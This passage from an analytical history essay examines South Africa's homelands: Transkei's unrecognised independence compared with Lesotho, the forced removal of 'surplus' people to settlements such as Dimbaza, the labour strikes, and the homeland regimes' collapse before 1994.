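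Stultz's argument is strongest for a family that lived in Transkei and dealt mainly with its officials. A clerk in Umtata, the capital, gained a career and no longer had to use a separate entrance. But a large minority of Xhosa speakers lived in the white areas. A family in Soweto gained nothing from desegregation in Umtata but still lost its citizenship. Before independence, Desmond Tutu, then an Anglican bishop, complained that many of these people would have to take the citizenship of "a country that many do not know at all".

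Stultz and Biko also disagreed about whether accepting independence for Transkei would make an equal vote in South Africa harder to win. South Africa held an election with an equal vote only fifteen years after Stultz's book, so he was probably too pessimistic about the chances of one. But few people expected that in 1979, and the early date does not prove that Transkei's independence had delayed it. The citizenship clause is a better reason to side with Biko, because it made Transkeians give up their legal claim to a vote in South Africa in exchange for independence. They therefore could not treat independence as a first step towards that vote.

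### Why other countries refused recognition

On the day Transkei became independent, the United Nations General Assembly rejected its independence as invalid and called on all governments to refuse recognition. The vote was 134 to none, with only the United States abstaining. Only South Africa ever recognised Transkei, and only South Africa and the homeland states recognised the other three.

At the time, not everyone thought it inevitable that the homelands would fail to win international recognition. Britain had recently given independence to territories that were small, poor and dependent on South Africa. Evans (2019), in *Contextualising Apartheid at the End of Empire*, describes homeland independence as deliberate mimicry of British decolonisation, and notes that by mid-century many politicians accepted partition as a respectable way to settle ethnic conflict, as in India and Palestine.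 Leaders in Britain and the United States refused for years to rule out recognition, since the homelands offered a conservative alternative to majority rule. Israel was a prominent supporter of the homeland governments.

South Africa had been preparing its case for Transkeian independence for some time. When Ethiopia and Liberia took it to the International Court of Justice over South West Africa, W. W. M. Eiselen testified in 1965 that the Transkei was already "independent in most ways", which Dugard calls a gross exaggeration. Before 1976 South Africa's foreign ministry also trained Transkeian diplomats for posts in the main Western countries, which suggests it expected at least some of those countries to recognise the Transkei.

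Dugard thinks other governments might have recognised Transkei if it had been allowed to look like an ordinary new state. In his view, the compulsory transfer of nationality made recognition impossible because it revealed that the purpose of independence was to get rid of black South Africans. He may give the nationality clause too much weight. The General Assembly had already told its members in 1973 and 1975 not to recognise any homeland, and in June 1976 the police had shot schoolchildren in Soweto. After that, recognising anything Pretoria had created would have been politically very damaging for a Western government. Still, General Assembly votes do not bind governments on recognition, so a few friendly ones could have recognised Transkei, and the clause gave them a good reason not to.

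After Transkei failed to win international recognition, South Africa seems to have lost interest in it. Dugard found little discussion of recognition when Bophuthatswana became independent and none when Venda did. The policy still worked inside South Africa, where courts and officials treated the new citizens as aliens regardless of the United Nations' position. Non-recognition did not restore South African citizenship to any Transkeian.

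### Lesotho: the same economy with a seat at the United Nations

Dependence on wages earned in South Africa does not seem enough to make Transkei a fraud, since Lesotho depended on them too. In the mid-1970s well over 100,000 of Lesotho's people worked in South Africa, from a population of little more than a million. South Africa also surrounded Lesotho completely, whereas Transkei had a coast. Yet Lesotho had been a member of the United Nations since 1966, and hardly anyone questioned that it was a real country.

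The anthropologist James Ferguson took up this comparison in *Paradoxes of Sovereignty and Independence* (1997). He argued that the distinction between "real" and "pseudo" nations concealed how similar Lesotho and Transkei were and affected how people explained their poverty. Observers attributed Transkei's poverty to apartheid, which had crowded people onto too little land and barred them from the cities. They attributed Lesotho's to its mountains, eroded soil and poor farming methods, and prescribed development projects. Yet both populations had lost land to white settlers and sold their labour to the same mines. Because Lesotho was recognised as a nation, observers treated its poverty as a technical problem of a "less developed country" instead of asking who had taken what from whom.

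The argument counts against the view that a homeland's main problem was lack of recognition. If other governments had recognised Transkei, its hunger might also have been treated as a problem for agricultural advisers rather than a political one, and the South African government would have welcomed that.

Ferguson is persuasive about how recognition changed the way people described Lesotho's poverty, but it also brought practical benefits. Foreign governments and agencies could give Lesotho aid directly. In his earlier book *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), Ferguson put official aid to the country in 1979 at $64 million, or about $49 a person. He doubted that the projects did much for farmers, but they paid for roads, clinics and salaries without Pretoria's approval. Lesotho could also give refuge to opponents of apartheid, whereas Transkei's police arrested them.

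As a recognised state, Lesotho could take its disputes with South Africa to the UN Security Council. In December 1976 it complained that South Africa had closed border posts between Lesotho and Transkei to force Lesotho to recognise the new state. The council praised Lesotho's refusal, condemned the pressure and asked other countries to help Lesotho financially. Transkei could not have taken its quarrel over East Griqualand to the council, because the council's members did not recognise it as a state.

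This protection had limits. South African soldiers raided Maseru, Lesotho's capital, in December 1982 and killed 42 people. In January 1986 South Africa blockaded the country, and within three weeks Lesotho's army overthrew the prime minister, Leabua Jonathan. The new rulers expelled members of the ANC. Like Transkei, Lesotho could not set mine wages or decide the number of jobs on the mines.

Recognition also made it harder for people in Lesotho to claim anything from South Africa. They lived across an international border, and almost nobody thought South Africa owed them a vote for having mined its gold. Few people abroad had accepted that Transkeians were foreigners, so Transkeians kept their claim. According to Peace Accords Matrix, South Africa's parliament passed a law on 15 December 1993 that restored citizenship to people from the four homelands in time for them to vote in the first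 election open to everyone. Most miners from Lesotho had worked beside people from the homelands for decades, but as citizens of another country they had no South African citizenship to recover.

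## Removal of people no longer wanted as workers

The citizenship laws assigned people to homelands on paper. From 1960 the government also moved large numbers of them there, mostly from white farms and towns. Employers had complained of a shortage of African workers for much of the previous century, and the reserves had helped to supply those workers. In the twenty years after 1960, the homelands also had to house a growing number of people whom employers did not need.

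A surplus population consists of people who need wages to live but whom no employer wants to hire. People in a labour reserve also need wages, but employers need their labour, which gives them some bargaining power. When Malawi called its miners home in 1974, the South African mines had to replace more than 100,000 men. If the widows and pensioners in a resettlement village had refused to work, no company would have been affected. Both kinds of people could live in the same homeland and even belong to the same family. A man might have a mine contract while officials classed his wife and mother as unproductive.

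"Surplus" here means more people than employers wanted, regardless of how many the land could support. The researchers and activists who documented the removals in the early 1980s named their group the Surplus People Project, using the word as an accusation.

### Tractors and tenants

In 1913 white farmers wanted more labour tenants. By the 1960s many farmers had tractors, and combine harvesters followed. Suppose a maize farmer has twelve tenant families, each using ten hectares. With oxen he cannot plough those 120 hectares himself, so he loses little income by letting the families use them, and he needs all twelve families at harvest. With a tractor and four permanent workers, he can plant the whole farm. He no longer needs the other eight families, and he could use their plots to grow maize to sell. He may gain by evicting them even though they work without wages.

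The evictions also had causes other than mechanisation. Evans notes that the number of African tenants had apparently been growing as fewer whites owned more of the land and many of them lived elsewhere. Organised white farmers wanted these tenants gone, and the government took up their cause. Farmers also objected to "black spots", land that Africans held in areas otherwise owned by whites. Mechanisation cannot explain removals from this land, because the people there farmed for themselves and had not lost jobs to machines. The government forced the Bakwena ba Magopa off their land in the Transvaal, but communities in the corridor between Ciskei and Transkei resisted with more success.

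Some farmers still complained of labour shortages, although unskilled workers seemed plentiful. Knight pointed out that these farmers were short of workers at the wages they paid. Better-paid work seemed to be available elsewhere at the time, and he doubted that many people in the reserves were poor enough to choose farm work.

By 1981 some people in the homelands were poor and had little hope of finding work. Lacey, in *Feudalism in the age of computers*, quotes a man looking for work in Herschel, a district that had sold 30,000 bags of corn in 1873. He said that the only hope was work on the farms, because "not even the mines want us now". South Africa was having a short economic boom, but it barely affected recruitment in the homelands, which suggests that many others were in his position.

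### Who had to go

In 1967 the department in charge of African affairs sent local officials General Circular 25, which described Africans as temporary residents of the white areas who were expected to leave once they were "no longer fit for work or superfluous in the labour market". It listed the old, the disabled, widows, women with dependent children, and people whom white farmers no longer needed. It also listed African doctors, lawyers and traders, unless other Africans in the towns needed their services. Doctors had plenty of work, so "superfluous" could also mean that someone was not working for whites.

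During the 1950s officials could convict people under the pass laws, but many of those they wanted to expel from the cities had no relatives or land in a homeland. To have somewhere to send them, the government created "closer settlements", villages of house plots for people without fields. According to Evans, mass removal of Africans from the cities became possible only after planners had laid out such villages in the reserves.

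The largest group came from white farms, often not far away. Some left before the farmer could evict them, and officials promised others a "land of milk and honey", a phrase they chose to appeal to members of African Zionist churches. Evans argues that these moves were not voluntary, because people who stayed risked losing their homes with nowhere to go. The second-largest group came from towns. Police rounded up households, sometimes at gunpoint, and put them on government trucks or trains, often without telling them where they were going. The government also banished political activists to the settlements.

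### How many people moved

Estimates differ largely because they count different removals. Evans estimates that 2.5 million people were relocated between 1960 and 1980 to new settlements in the homelands or on their edges. The Surplus People Project, which published a five-volume report in 1983, put all removals from 1960 to 1983 at about 3.5 million. Its total includes more than 800,000 people whom the government moved under the Group Areas Act, the law that divided towns into racial zones. Most were Coloured or Indian, and they were usually moved within the same town.

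Later scholars often overlook this distinction. Abel (2019), in *Long-Run Effects of Forced Resettlement*, and Carrillo, Charris and Iglesias (2022), in *Moved to Poverty?*, both say that 3.5 million people went to the homelands between 1960 and 1980. Evans (2019) is more careful, giving 3.5 million for relocations of every kind and at least a million, probably many more, for moves to homeland townships. The better estimate for the homelands is 2.5 million, but it is approximate because nobody kept a full count of farm evictions.

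As a rough check, population figures are compatible with 2.5 million removals but do not prove that number. Simkins estimated that the homelands' population rose from 4.7 million in 1960 to 11.3 million in 1980. If births alone had increased it by, say, 2.7 per cent a year, it would have reached about 8 million. Removals, other migration and redrawn borders must account for the remaining 3 million or so. When the government transferred KwaMashu to KwaZulu in 1977, for example, everyone in the township became a homeland resident without moving.

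The most extreme growth was in Qwaqwa, the small Southern Sotho homeland on the northern border of Lesotho. Its population rose from 24,000 in 1970 to 400,000 in 1982, and most of the newcomers came from white farms. The government's map of nations had not matched where most Southern Sotho people lived. Around 1970 fewer than 2 per cent of them lived in their official homeland, and evictions then increased that share.

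Qwaqwa's leader, Chief Mopeli, welcomed the arrivals, including people who spoke other languages. Some of the arrivals were Sotho speakers whom Lucas Mangope's government had persecuted in Bophuthatswana. Mopeli gained supporters by giving the newcomers somewhere to live. Matanzima, by contrast, objected to large-scale resettlement in Transkei. A leader's attitude could affect which homeland people went to, but neither man could stop a farmer from evicting his tenants or give the newcomers the right to look for work in Johannesburg.

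### Dimbaza

Dimbaza, Sada and Ilinge were among the settlements in the Ciskei that critics called "dumping grounds". Evans writes that when the first families arrived in such places, large households had to share one-roomed dwellings that barely kept out the weather. The settlements had no clinic, running water or sanitation, and few jobs apart from seasonal farm work and building the township. Many families lived on meagre government rations and food from soup kitchens.

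Children died from malnutrition and dirty water. Cultural Survival reports that infant mortality reached 200 deaths per 1,000 live births in some resettlement areas, compared with the figure of 128 that Butler and colleagues gave for the homelands. It also puts unemployment in the Ciskei at between 25 and 50 per cent. The wide range suggests that nobody had measured it well, and it is unclear how to count a woman who would have taken a job but could not legally travel to one.

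The settlements made the news despite their remoteness. In 1971 the priest Cosmas Desmond published *The Discarded People*, an account of resettlement that caused an international scandal. The Black Sash, an organisation of white women opposed to apartheid, campaigned against the removals, as did the clergyman David Russell. The film *Last Grave at Dimbaza* showed Dimbaza to audiences around the world in 1974. The government responded by building more township housing and bringing in the textile factories.

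The Ciskei's own institutions had not obtained these improvements. The South African government was trying to persuade foreign governments that the homelands were developing nations, and pictures of children's graves threatened that effort. The publicity did not end the removals, which continued into the 1980s.

### A store of unemployed workers?

Wolpe had argued in 1972 that families in the reserves subsidised wages by growing food, but this could not explain the new settlements, which had no fields. He and the historian Martin Legassick offered a different explanation in *The Bantustans and Capital Accumulation in South Africa* (1976), using Marx's idea of an industrial reserve army, the pool of unemployed people that forms when firms replace workers with machines. Employers can hire from this pool when business is good, and it makes people with jobs more afraid of losing them. Legassick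 and Wolpe argued that South Africa was keeping its unemployed in the homelands, rather than near the factories, where unemployed people usually live.

According to *The Role of the Labour Bureaux*, most Marxist writers thought this arrangement also had a political purpose, because unemployed people were weak and isolated in the countryside. Officials could call up workers through the labour bureaux while keeping the rest of the unemployed out of the cities, where they might organise.

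The mines' recruiting in the mid-1970s fits this theory well. After Malawi withdrew its men, the number of Transkeians on the mines more than tripled in four years, so there had evidently been a large reserve of workers. Similarly, a farmer who evicted a family to a nearby village could rehire some of its members for the harvest without giving them land or housing for the rest of the year.

It is harder to see how other people in the settlements were useful to employers. An unemployed man puts downward pressure on wages if he can offer to do someone's job for less, but the law prevented men in Dimbaza from going to Johannesburg to make that offer. The very old and the seriously ill could not have taken a job anywhere. Murray, in *Ethnic nationalism and structural unemployment*, described the people the government relocated as above all "redundant" to the white economy, and for many of them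 that word is more accurate than "reserve". The man in Herschel fits the idea of a reserve better, since he was looking for work and hoped to find it on a farm.

Evans gives more weight to politics. The large removals followed the protests of 1959 and 1960, including the Pondoland revolt and the Sharpeville demonstration against passes, where police shot dead 69 people. The government wanted to prevent further opposition, reduce the African population of the cities and satisfy white farmers. In her 2019 article, she compares the planned villages with those that colonial governments elsewhere used to control people during wars against nationalist movements.

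The timing supports her explanation, since South Africa's economy grew quickly in the 1960s and a general lack of jobs is unlikely to have started the removals. Her explanation also accounts for the removal of the doctors and African landowners, who are hard to describe as a reserve of cheap labour.

However, the farmers' demands were partly a result of the economic change that Legassick and Wolpe described. In 1913 farmers had asked Parliament to help them get more work out of their tenants. Fifty years later many wanted the government to remove the tenants, partly because farms had mechanised. Labour was also plentiful. If the mines and farms had still been desperate for unskilled workers, they would probably have resisted a policy that made so many people harder to hire.

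### The commuters of KwaNdebele

Some resettled people still had jobs in white South Africa. KwaNdebele's settlements became dormitories for people who commuted by bus to Pretoria. David Goldblatt photographed these commuters for *The Transported of KwaNdebele* (1989). They had to leave home in the middle of the night, so many slept on the way to work.

Employers wanted these commuters' labour, so they were not a surplus population, but the government did not want them to live near their jobs. A miner from the Transkei slept at the mine during his contract while his family lived in the homeland, whereas a commuter slept in the homeland too, so the white city did not have to house him. The South African government subsidised the buses, and the workers lost hours of sleep and time with their children.

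According to Carrillo and colleagues, about 13 per cent of employed people living in the homelands in 1980 reported working in a white area. This figure covers only people the census counted as homeland residents, so it may miss many migrants who were away on contracts.

### Women and the young

Resettlement affected people differently depending on their sex, their age and when they arrived. Most people in the new settlements were women, children or old people. Men from the towns who could get contracts left again for the mines or cities, and many never came back. Women had to look after the young and the old in places without a clinic or a tap, and this work and the pass laws kept them from looking for jobs elsewhere. Households that received money from a migrant could cope much better than those that depended on rations.

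Evans found in her research on the Ciskei that people experienced removal differently. Younger adults who left farms for the townships' schools and houses could live independently of their parents. Many younger women went on illegally to the cities, where they could earn more than on a nearby farm. An older man who had built up a herd as a labour tenant had much more to lose, because the new settlements had no room for cattle and he was unlikely to get another job.

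The benefits to the young do not make the policy more defensible. Evans points out that people had very few options. The government could also have built schools on or near the farms, letting young people get an education without their families having to move.

### Effects decades later

Abel studied whether resettlement had changed people's willingness to trust one another. He located the former settlement sites using the Surplus People Project's maps. Using answers collected between 2000 and 2010 by Afrobarometer, a public-opinion survey in African countries, he compared people living in the former resettlement areas with people in adjacent areas of the same homeland. Staying within one homeland reduces the risk of mistaking differences between homeland governments for effects of resettlement.

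Abel found that people in the resettlement areas were 7.7 percentage points more likely than those in adjacent areas to say that people in general could be trusted (about 27 per cent compared with about 20 per cent). They also reported 30 per cent less physical violence. The effects were at least as large among younger people, so they did not come only from the shared memories of those who had lived through the removals.

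He suggests that people became more equal when they arrived. They had lost their property, could not bring their cattle, and received plots of a standard size next to strangers. The settlements were also more ethnically mixed than the rest of the homelands, although the government aimed to separate ethnic groups. Greater diversity went together with more trust between groups only in the settlements, presumably because people who depended on their neighbours for food or child care had good reason to get on with them.

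Abel found that selective migration, urban growth and distance from the homeland border did not fully explain the results. However, resettlement may also have affected the neighbouring areas used for comparison. If people there lost grazing land to the newcomers, they may have become less trusting, which would make the settlements look more trusting by comparison. The study also cannot show whether the resettled families would have been more or less trusting if they had stayed.

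Carrillo and colleagues studied schooling and work, which Abel's study does not cover. The government set up authorities for the different homelands at different times. The researchers used these dates to predict how old each person from a white area would have been on moving to a homeland, and compared them with people of the same age born there. A predicted move at age nine reduced schooling by about 0.55 years, or 11 per cent of the average. The policy also made people 20 per cent less likely to work as adults and lowered their income by 5.6 per cent.

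People who had already finished school when the policy began showed no loss in education, which supports the result. The predicted ages must be fairly rough, though, because a farmer could evict a family years before or after its homeland got an authority. Children lost more when they moved to places with much worse schooling than they had left. So a child from Johannesburg would probably have lost more than one from a farm without a school, and some farm children may have gained, as the young people in Evans' research hoped to do.

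## Where opposition found power, and how the system ended

Africans whom no employer wanted could not win anything by refusing to work. Other Africans did jobs that mines, docks and factories depended on, but until the 1970s the law and the police made it very hard for them to bargain. Strikes by Africans were illegal. Membership of African trade unions fell from more than 60,000 in 1961 to 16,040 by 1969.

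### The Durban strikes of 1973

On 9 January 1973 about 2,000 workers at Coronation Brick and Tile in Durban went on strike for higher pay. Over the next three months more than 60,000 people, at probably over 150 firms, did the same. The fullest account, *The Durban Strikes 1973* (Turner 1974), draws on press reports and interviews with 95 African workers. Rick Turner taught politics at the University of Natal. His name did not appear on the first edition because the government had served a banning order on him during the strikes.

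The strikers gathered outside their factories, and many refused to elect a negotiating committee because they expected managers to victimise anyone who served on it. One worker explained that if the whole firm went on strike, "we can't all be fired at once". The refusal also left the police without obvious leaders to arrest, and they used no force against the strikers.

KwaZulu's location probably helped the strikes spread. Parts of the homeland lay next to Durban's factories, so most workers commuted, sharing buses and neighbourhoods with people from other firms. The men at Coronation, by contrast, lived in a company hostel.

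Many strikers asked for R20 a week, which would have raised their pay by 50 to 100 per cent. Most got an extra R1.50 to R2.50. Two-thirds of the workers interviewed earned R12 to R18 a week, so for them this was a rise of roughly 8 to 21 per cent. The strikers settled for so much less because they had no savings. One employer told his workers that they could strike for only a day or two, and they returned when he threatened to dismiss them.

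KwaZulu's government had no power over wages in Durban, but one of its members, Barney Dladla, used his office to support the strikers publicly. Africans then had no legally recognised unions to represent them. Buthelezi dismissed Dladla in 1974.

### Legal unions and the mine strike of 1987

Historians often date the independent union movement from the Durban strikes, according to the review article *Writing the 1973 Durban strikes*. African unions had existed long before then, but new ones grew quickly after 1973. Friedman, in *From Class Room to Class Struggle*, traces part of the new unions' character to Turner, whose students helped organise them and shared his belief that workers should control their own unions. An unknown gunman shot Turner dead at his home in 1978.

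In 1979 Parliament opened the official bargaining system to unions with African members. Registration made bargaining easier, but some organisers feared that it would also give the government control over them. The British scholar Richard Hyman had predicted something like this reform in a 1975 review of Turner's book. He wrote that only legal African unions could contain the new militancy, and that even they might fail in a country where class conflict was also racial. He was right to doubt them, because legal unions gave workers a protected place to organise, and many of those workers also wanted the vote.

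The National Union of Mineworkers (NUM), founded in 1982, became South Africa's largest union within five years. *NUM, the 1987 strike and its Aftermath*, a thesis chapter by someone who worked on the union's job-creation scheme, explains how the mine hostels helped it grow. Each gold-mine hostel held 3,000 to 5,000 men. Companies had built the hostels to control workers, but once the union had members inside, it could recruit room by room. Workers then elected shaft stewards to take their complaints to managers. The stewards replaced the indunas, headmen whom managers had appointed, often on the advice of chiefs in the workers' home areas.

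In August 1987 the union called a strike for a 30 per cent pay rise. It said 340,000 miners took part, while the Chamber of Mines said no more than 240,000 did. The strike was legal, but Time reported that employers could still dismiss strikers for breach of contract, that strike funds were illegal, and that replacements were easy to find. The Anglo American Corporation dismissed tens of thousands of men and decided to dismiss the rest of its workforce. The union gave in after three weeks.

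According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mineworkers’ Strike Ends in S. Africa*, nine miners died during the strike and more than 500 people were injured. The union accepted the pay rises of 15 to 23 per cent that the companies had already introduced, and gained only better holiday pay and death benefits. The Christian Science Monitor's *Striking miners' retreat deals setback to black activism in S. Africa* judged that black power had challenged white power "and lost".

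That was a fair verdict on the pay claim. But the strike had been expensive for the companies too, and afterwards they accepted that they would have to deal with the union. According to the thesis chapter, this change helped the NUM win more in later years.

About 40,000 men did not get their jobs back. The mines blacklisted them, and companies bused them to the homelands and neighbouring countries. Men sent back to villages in the Transkei could no longer stop production together, as they had on the mines. The union tried to create work for them through co-operatives, but its planners found that the first two in the Transkei could each support about twenty people. The homelands were still useful to employers as places to send workers who had caused trouble.

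### Why the government repealed influx control

People who moved to town without permission did not need an organisation. A woman who left a resettlement village for Cape Town or Johannesburg was usually just trying to earn more. Once she had a room and knew who was hiring, her sister could follow more easily. Police arrested enormous numbers of people like them, but there was no leader whose arrest would have stopped the migration.

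Influx control had never closed the gap between what people could earn in a city and in a homeland. By the 1980s many manufacturers also wanted experienced workers who lived nearby, and the Rikhoto ruling of 1983 had made it easier for long-serving migrants to stay. In 1986 the government repealed the pass laws. Evans notes that many people saw the repeal as an admission that the laws had failed to keep Africans out of the cities.

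The pass laws had been failing for decades, but the government repealed them only in 1986, when the townships had been in revolt since 1984 and it wanted to show that it could reform. Repeal was probably an easier concession than the vote because employers wanted it and enforcement was expensive.

Repeal did not give everyone the right to live where they liked. Evans argues that the government reorganised influx control more than it ended it. Officials could still use squatting and housing laws against people without an approved place to live, and citizens of the four TBVC states were still foreigners in law. But a man from Lebowa no longer needed a labour bureau's permission to look for work in Johannesburg. Homeland leaders had asked for changes to influx control in the 1970s without success, and the people who ignored it had done more to make it unworkable.

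### Banished activists, schools and strikes in the homelands

From the 1960s the government banished many political activists to the homelands, often when they came out of prison. In the Ciskei it sent members of the African National Congress (ANC) and the Pan Africanist Congress (PAC) to Dimbaza, Sada and Ilinge, settlements that also received people removed from towns and farms. The security police watched the activists there, and the homeland authorities harassed them.

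This put experienced organisers among people who had good reason to be angry. Evans describes how activists from Port Elizabeth and elsewhere rebuilt underground networks in Sada and Ilinge. They helped set up ANC operations that Chris Hani ran from Maseru, the capital of Lesotho. They also taught young people politics under cover of sports clubs and study groups. Women hosted meetings, ran safe houses and carried messages and weapons. Officials tended to think of them as wives and mothers, which made this work easier to hide.

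The homeland governments also built secondary schools in the new townships because they wanted educated clerks and teachers, but pupils who learned to read could also read banned pamphlets. Evans thinks the schools helped to politicise a generation, and she cites research on students from the University of the North, in Lebowa, who became teachers and took Black Consciousness ideas into their classrooms. Schooling was probably not enough by itself, and these pupils were also growing up with rising unemployment and seeing the police break up protests.

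In the 1980s youth groups, unions, civic associations and women's organisations in Ciskei and Lebowa joined the United Democratic Front (UDF), a national anti-apartheid alliance formed in 1983. Homeland governments responded with emergency powers and vigilantes, and South Africa's army secretly armed and trained some of the vigilantes.

Homeland employees also became a problem for Pretoria. In the early 1990s teachers and nurses went on strike for the same pay as their counterparts in the rest of South Africa. The homeland governments could not afford it, so Pretoria paid for rises to keep those governments from collapsing. Each settlement strengthened the case for equal pay elsewhere and made it plain that Pretoria was the real employer. Many strikers then demanded that their homeland rejoin South Africa. Pretoria had created these jobs partly to win support for the homelands, but they now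 brought very little support even as they cost more.

### Transkei under Holomisa

Transkei had looked like the safest homeland. Peires (1992), in *The Implosion of Transkei and Ciskei*, writes that it had no trade unions before 1989 and that repression had kept the UDF out. Its educated elite mostly worked for the government or held government trading licences.

The government collapsed because of corruption and a family quarrel. Kaiser Matanzima retired as president in 1986 and left his brother George, the prime minister, in charge. George accepted R500,000 in a cardboard box in return for a housing contract. The auditor-general started an official inquiry by slipping the authorisation into a pile of routine papers, which George signed. Meanwhile, Kaiser tried to return to power.

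The army had its own grievances. Kaiser had put former Rhodesian special forces soldiers in charge of it, and in February 1987 it attacked the palace of Ciskei's president. The raid failed, and George tried to blame his officers. In April officers expelled the Rhodesians, and in September they forced George to resign. On 30 December they overthrew his successor, Stella Sigcau, after 86 days in office. The army's commander, Bantu Holomisa, became head of a military council.

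At first the coup seemed to suit Pretoria. Kaiser's supporters filled the new cabinet, and South African security police pursued suspected members of Umkhonto we Sizwe (MK), the ANC's armed wing, inside Transkei. Peires repeats a story that Kaiser had planned the coup from a hospital bed with help from South African officials. The TRC thought it more likely that the homeland's army had acted on its own.

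Holomisa broke with Kaiser over who should be paramount chief of the Thembu. The previous paramount, Sabata Dalindyebo, had supported the ANC and died in exile. Kaiser backed the son of the man he had installed in Sabata's place, but Holomisa blocked him. This was a customary matter, so Pretoria had no good grounds for interfering. In October 1989 tens of thousands attended Sabata's reburial, where supporters flew the ANC's flag openly in Transkei for the first time in thirty years. Officials had hoped chieftaincy would keep rural people away from African nationalism, but here it brought them together with the ANC.

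Within a week the Transkei government released six MK prisoners. Later that month it announced that it would lift its bans on the ANC and the PAC. South Africa did not lift its own bans until February 1990. According to Douek's *‘They Became Afraid When They Saw Us’* (2013), Transkei became a regional stronghold for the ANC and MK.

If a magistrate in the old Transkei reserve had released the prisoners, Pretoria could have dismissed him and arrested them again the same day. Holomisa had prisons, courts and an army, and under South African law he governed a foreign state. Pretoria had sent troops into Bophuthatswana to restore a friendly president after a coup in February 1988, but invading Transkei to remove its government would have been much harder to reconcile with Pretoria's claim that the homelands were independent.

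South Africa also put financial and political pressure on Transkei. In August 1989 it threatened to stop paying Transkei's share of regional customs revenue, just over R200 million every three months, because Transkei banned imports of South African sorghum beer. Pretoria had not protested when Kaiser introduced the ban in 1985, and Ciskei and Bophuthatswana had similar bans. F. W. de Klerk, South Africa's president since 1989, visited Umtata in January 1990 and pressed Holomisa to restore civilian rule. He also said that Transkei could not rejoin South Africa by its own decision. Holomisa refused to hand over power. According to South African History Online, he argued that a civilian government would be Pretoria's puppet.

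In November 1990 Craig Duli, a former member of Transkei's military council, attempted a coup by leading an attack on an army base near Umtata. The coup failed, and at least fifteen men died, including Duli. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that South African security forces had supported the attempt. By March 1993 South African police had blockaded Transkei, accusing it of sheltering guerrillas. Later that year the South African army raided a house there and killed five children.

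Holomisa was an unelected military ruler, and his government could also be brutal. Transkei soldiers abducted suspected plotters from South Africa, and in a failed abduction in 1993 they killed three young men who apparently had no connection with the coup.

Holomisa's success also owed a lot to timing. Kaiser Matanzima had held the same formal powers in 1978, when he broke off relations with South Africa over East Griqualand and gained nothing. Holomisa had the ANC as an ally, and from 1990 he faced a government that was negotiating with it. Formal independence made his defiance possible, but it had been of little use to anyone in Transkei until the South African government was weaker and there was a national movement to join.

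### Whether the homelands helped to end apartheid

Peires suggests that the collapse of the homelands may have been one of the main reasons for de Klerk's reforms. The dates only partly support this. When de Klerk announced in February 1990 that he was lifting the bans on the ANC and other movements, Holomisa was the only ruler of a TBVC state openly working with the ANC. The coups in Ciskei and Venda followed in March and April. Also in April, six homeland leaders pulled out of talks with de Klerk at the ANC's request. The National Party decided to abandon the homeland policy in August 1991. The collapse is therefore a better explanation for the end of the homelands than for the decision to negotiate.

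Historians usually give several other reasons for that decision. Strikes and protests made the country harder to govern, and industry was short of skilled workers. Foreign sanctions and the loss of bank loans damaged the economy. The end of the Cold War made ministers less afraid that an ANC government would serve the Soviet Union.

The demand for skilled, settled workers helps to explain the repeal of the pass laws, after which the homelands were much less useful for controlling labour. Protests and strikes raised the cost of running the homelands. Sanctions presumably made that money harder to find, but Pretoria kept subsidising them until 1994, so it can't simply have run out of money. The end of the Cold War explains little about Transkei, because Holomisa's government announced before the Berlin Wall fell that it would legalise the ANC.

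Once ministers had accepted a vote for everyone, they no longer needed the homelands as a substitute for it, but they still hoped to use the homelands to win votes. Evans writes that the government tried to keep friendly homeland leaders as regional allies against the ANC, as it had done with some success before Namibia's first free election. This is one reason violence in several homelands got worse after 1990.

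### Ciskei and the shootings at Bhisho

Ciskei had the same formal powers as Transkei, and the South African government used them against the ANC. On 4 March 1990 army officers overthrew Lennox Sebe and asked Brigadier Oupa Gqozo to lead the new government. Peires believed that South Africa had been planning a coup in Ciskei, but the TRC found that South African security forces were apparently not involved. Gqozo began by letting political organisations operate freely, and the ANC expected him to act as Holomisa had in Transkei.

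Within six months South African military intelligence had set up a unit in Ciskei. Gqozo appointed his former army instructor, Jan Anton Nieuwoudt, to run it. Nieuwoudt took orders from the South African army, though Gqozo believed the unit worked for him. The TRC concluded that its main purpose was to turn Gqozo against the ANC. The unit closed in August 1991 after Ciskei officers exposed it, but by then Gqozo had brought back the unpopular system of government-appointed headmen, and the fighting between his supporters and the ANC's grew worse.

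On 7 September 1992 the ANC led a large march on Bhisho, Ciskei's capital, to demand political freedom there. Ciskei soldiers opened fire, killing 29 people and injuring more than 200. Evans holds the soldiers responsible for shooting at peaceful demonstrators, but she also thinks national ANC leaders had used a long-running local campaign to strengthen their position in the negotiations.

The comparison with Transkei suggests that independence in itself neither helped nor hurt the opposition. A homeland army could protect the ANC or shoot its supporters, depending on who commanded it and whom he trusted. Neither Holomisa nor Gqozo had won an election, so people in both homelands had to accept what a soldier decided. Pretoria also found it easier to deny responsibility for the shooting in Ciskei because the men who fired wore another state's uniform.

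The killings helped restart the national talks, which had broken down earlier that year. Later in September de Klerk signed a Record of Understanding with the ANC, without Buthelezi. In response, Buthelezi, Gqozo and Lucas Mangope of Bophuthatswana joined with right-wing whites in the Concerned South Africans Group. Its members opposed a unitary state and wanted strong regional governments, which would have let the homeland leaders keep much of their power.

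### The fall of Mangope

Mangope had more money than most homeland leaders, thanks to platinum and casinos. He had also had the support of South Africa's army, which returned him to office within hours of a coup in 1988. In 1994 he refused to let Bophuthatswana take part in the election planned for April.

Mangope's employees brought down his government in Bophuthatswana. In March 1994, civil servants went on strike because they were worried about what would happen to their pay and pensions once the homeland ceased to exist. Crowds joined them, and then the police mutinied. Mangope asked white right-wing allies for help, and armed men drove into Mmabatho, the capital. Some of them shot at black residents, which turned much of the homeland's army against them. A Bophuthatswana policeman killed three wounded white gunmen in front of journalists.

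South African troops moved in again, but this time Pretoria removed Mangope instead of rescuing him. His formal powers had not changed since 1988, but De Klerk's government now needed an election that the ANC would accept, and a friendly ruler who refused to hold one was no longer useful. Ciskei's police mutinied later that month, and Gqozo resigned.

### Buthelezi and the 1994 election

Buthelezi now had no homeland allies left in the Concerned South Africans Group, but he still would not take part in the election. He could hold out longer than Mangope because he had a large following of his own. Inkatha, the Zulu nationalist movement he led, had support in the countryside and among Zulu migrants around Johannesburg. He also controlled KwaZulu's police and payroll.

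Buthelezi was on fairly good terms with the ANC until 1979, when he revealed meetings that its leaders wanted to keep secret. In the 1980s Inkatha and the UDF began a conflict in Natal that came close to civil war. The South African security forces secretly gave Inkatha money, weapons and training, and this support became a scandal in 1991. In June 1992 Inkatha members massacred residents of Boipatong, a township south of Johannesburg.

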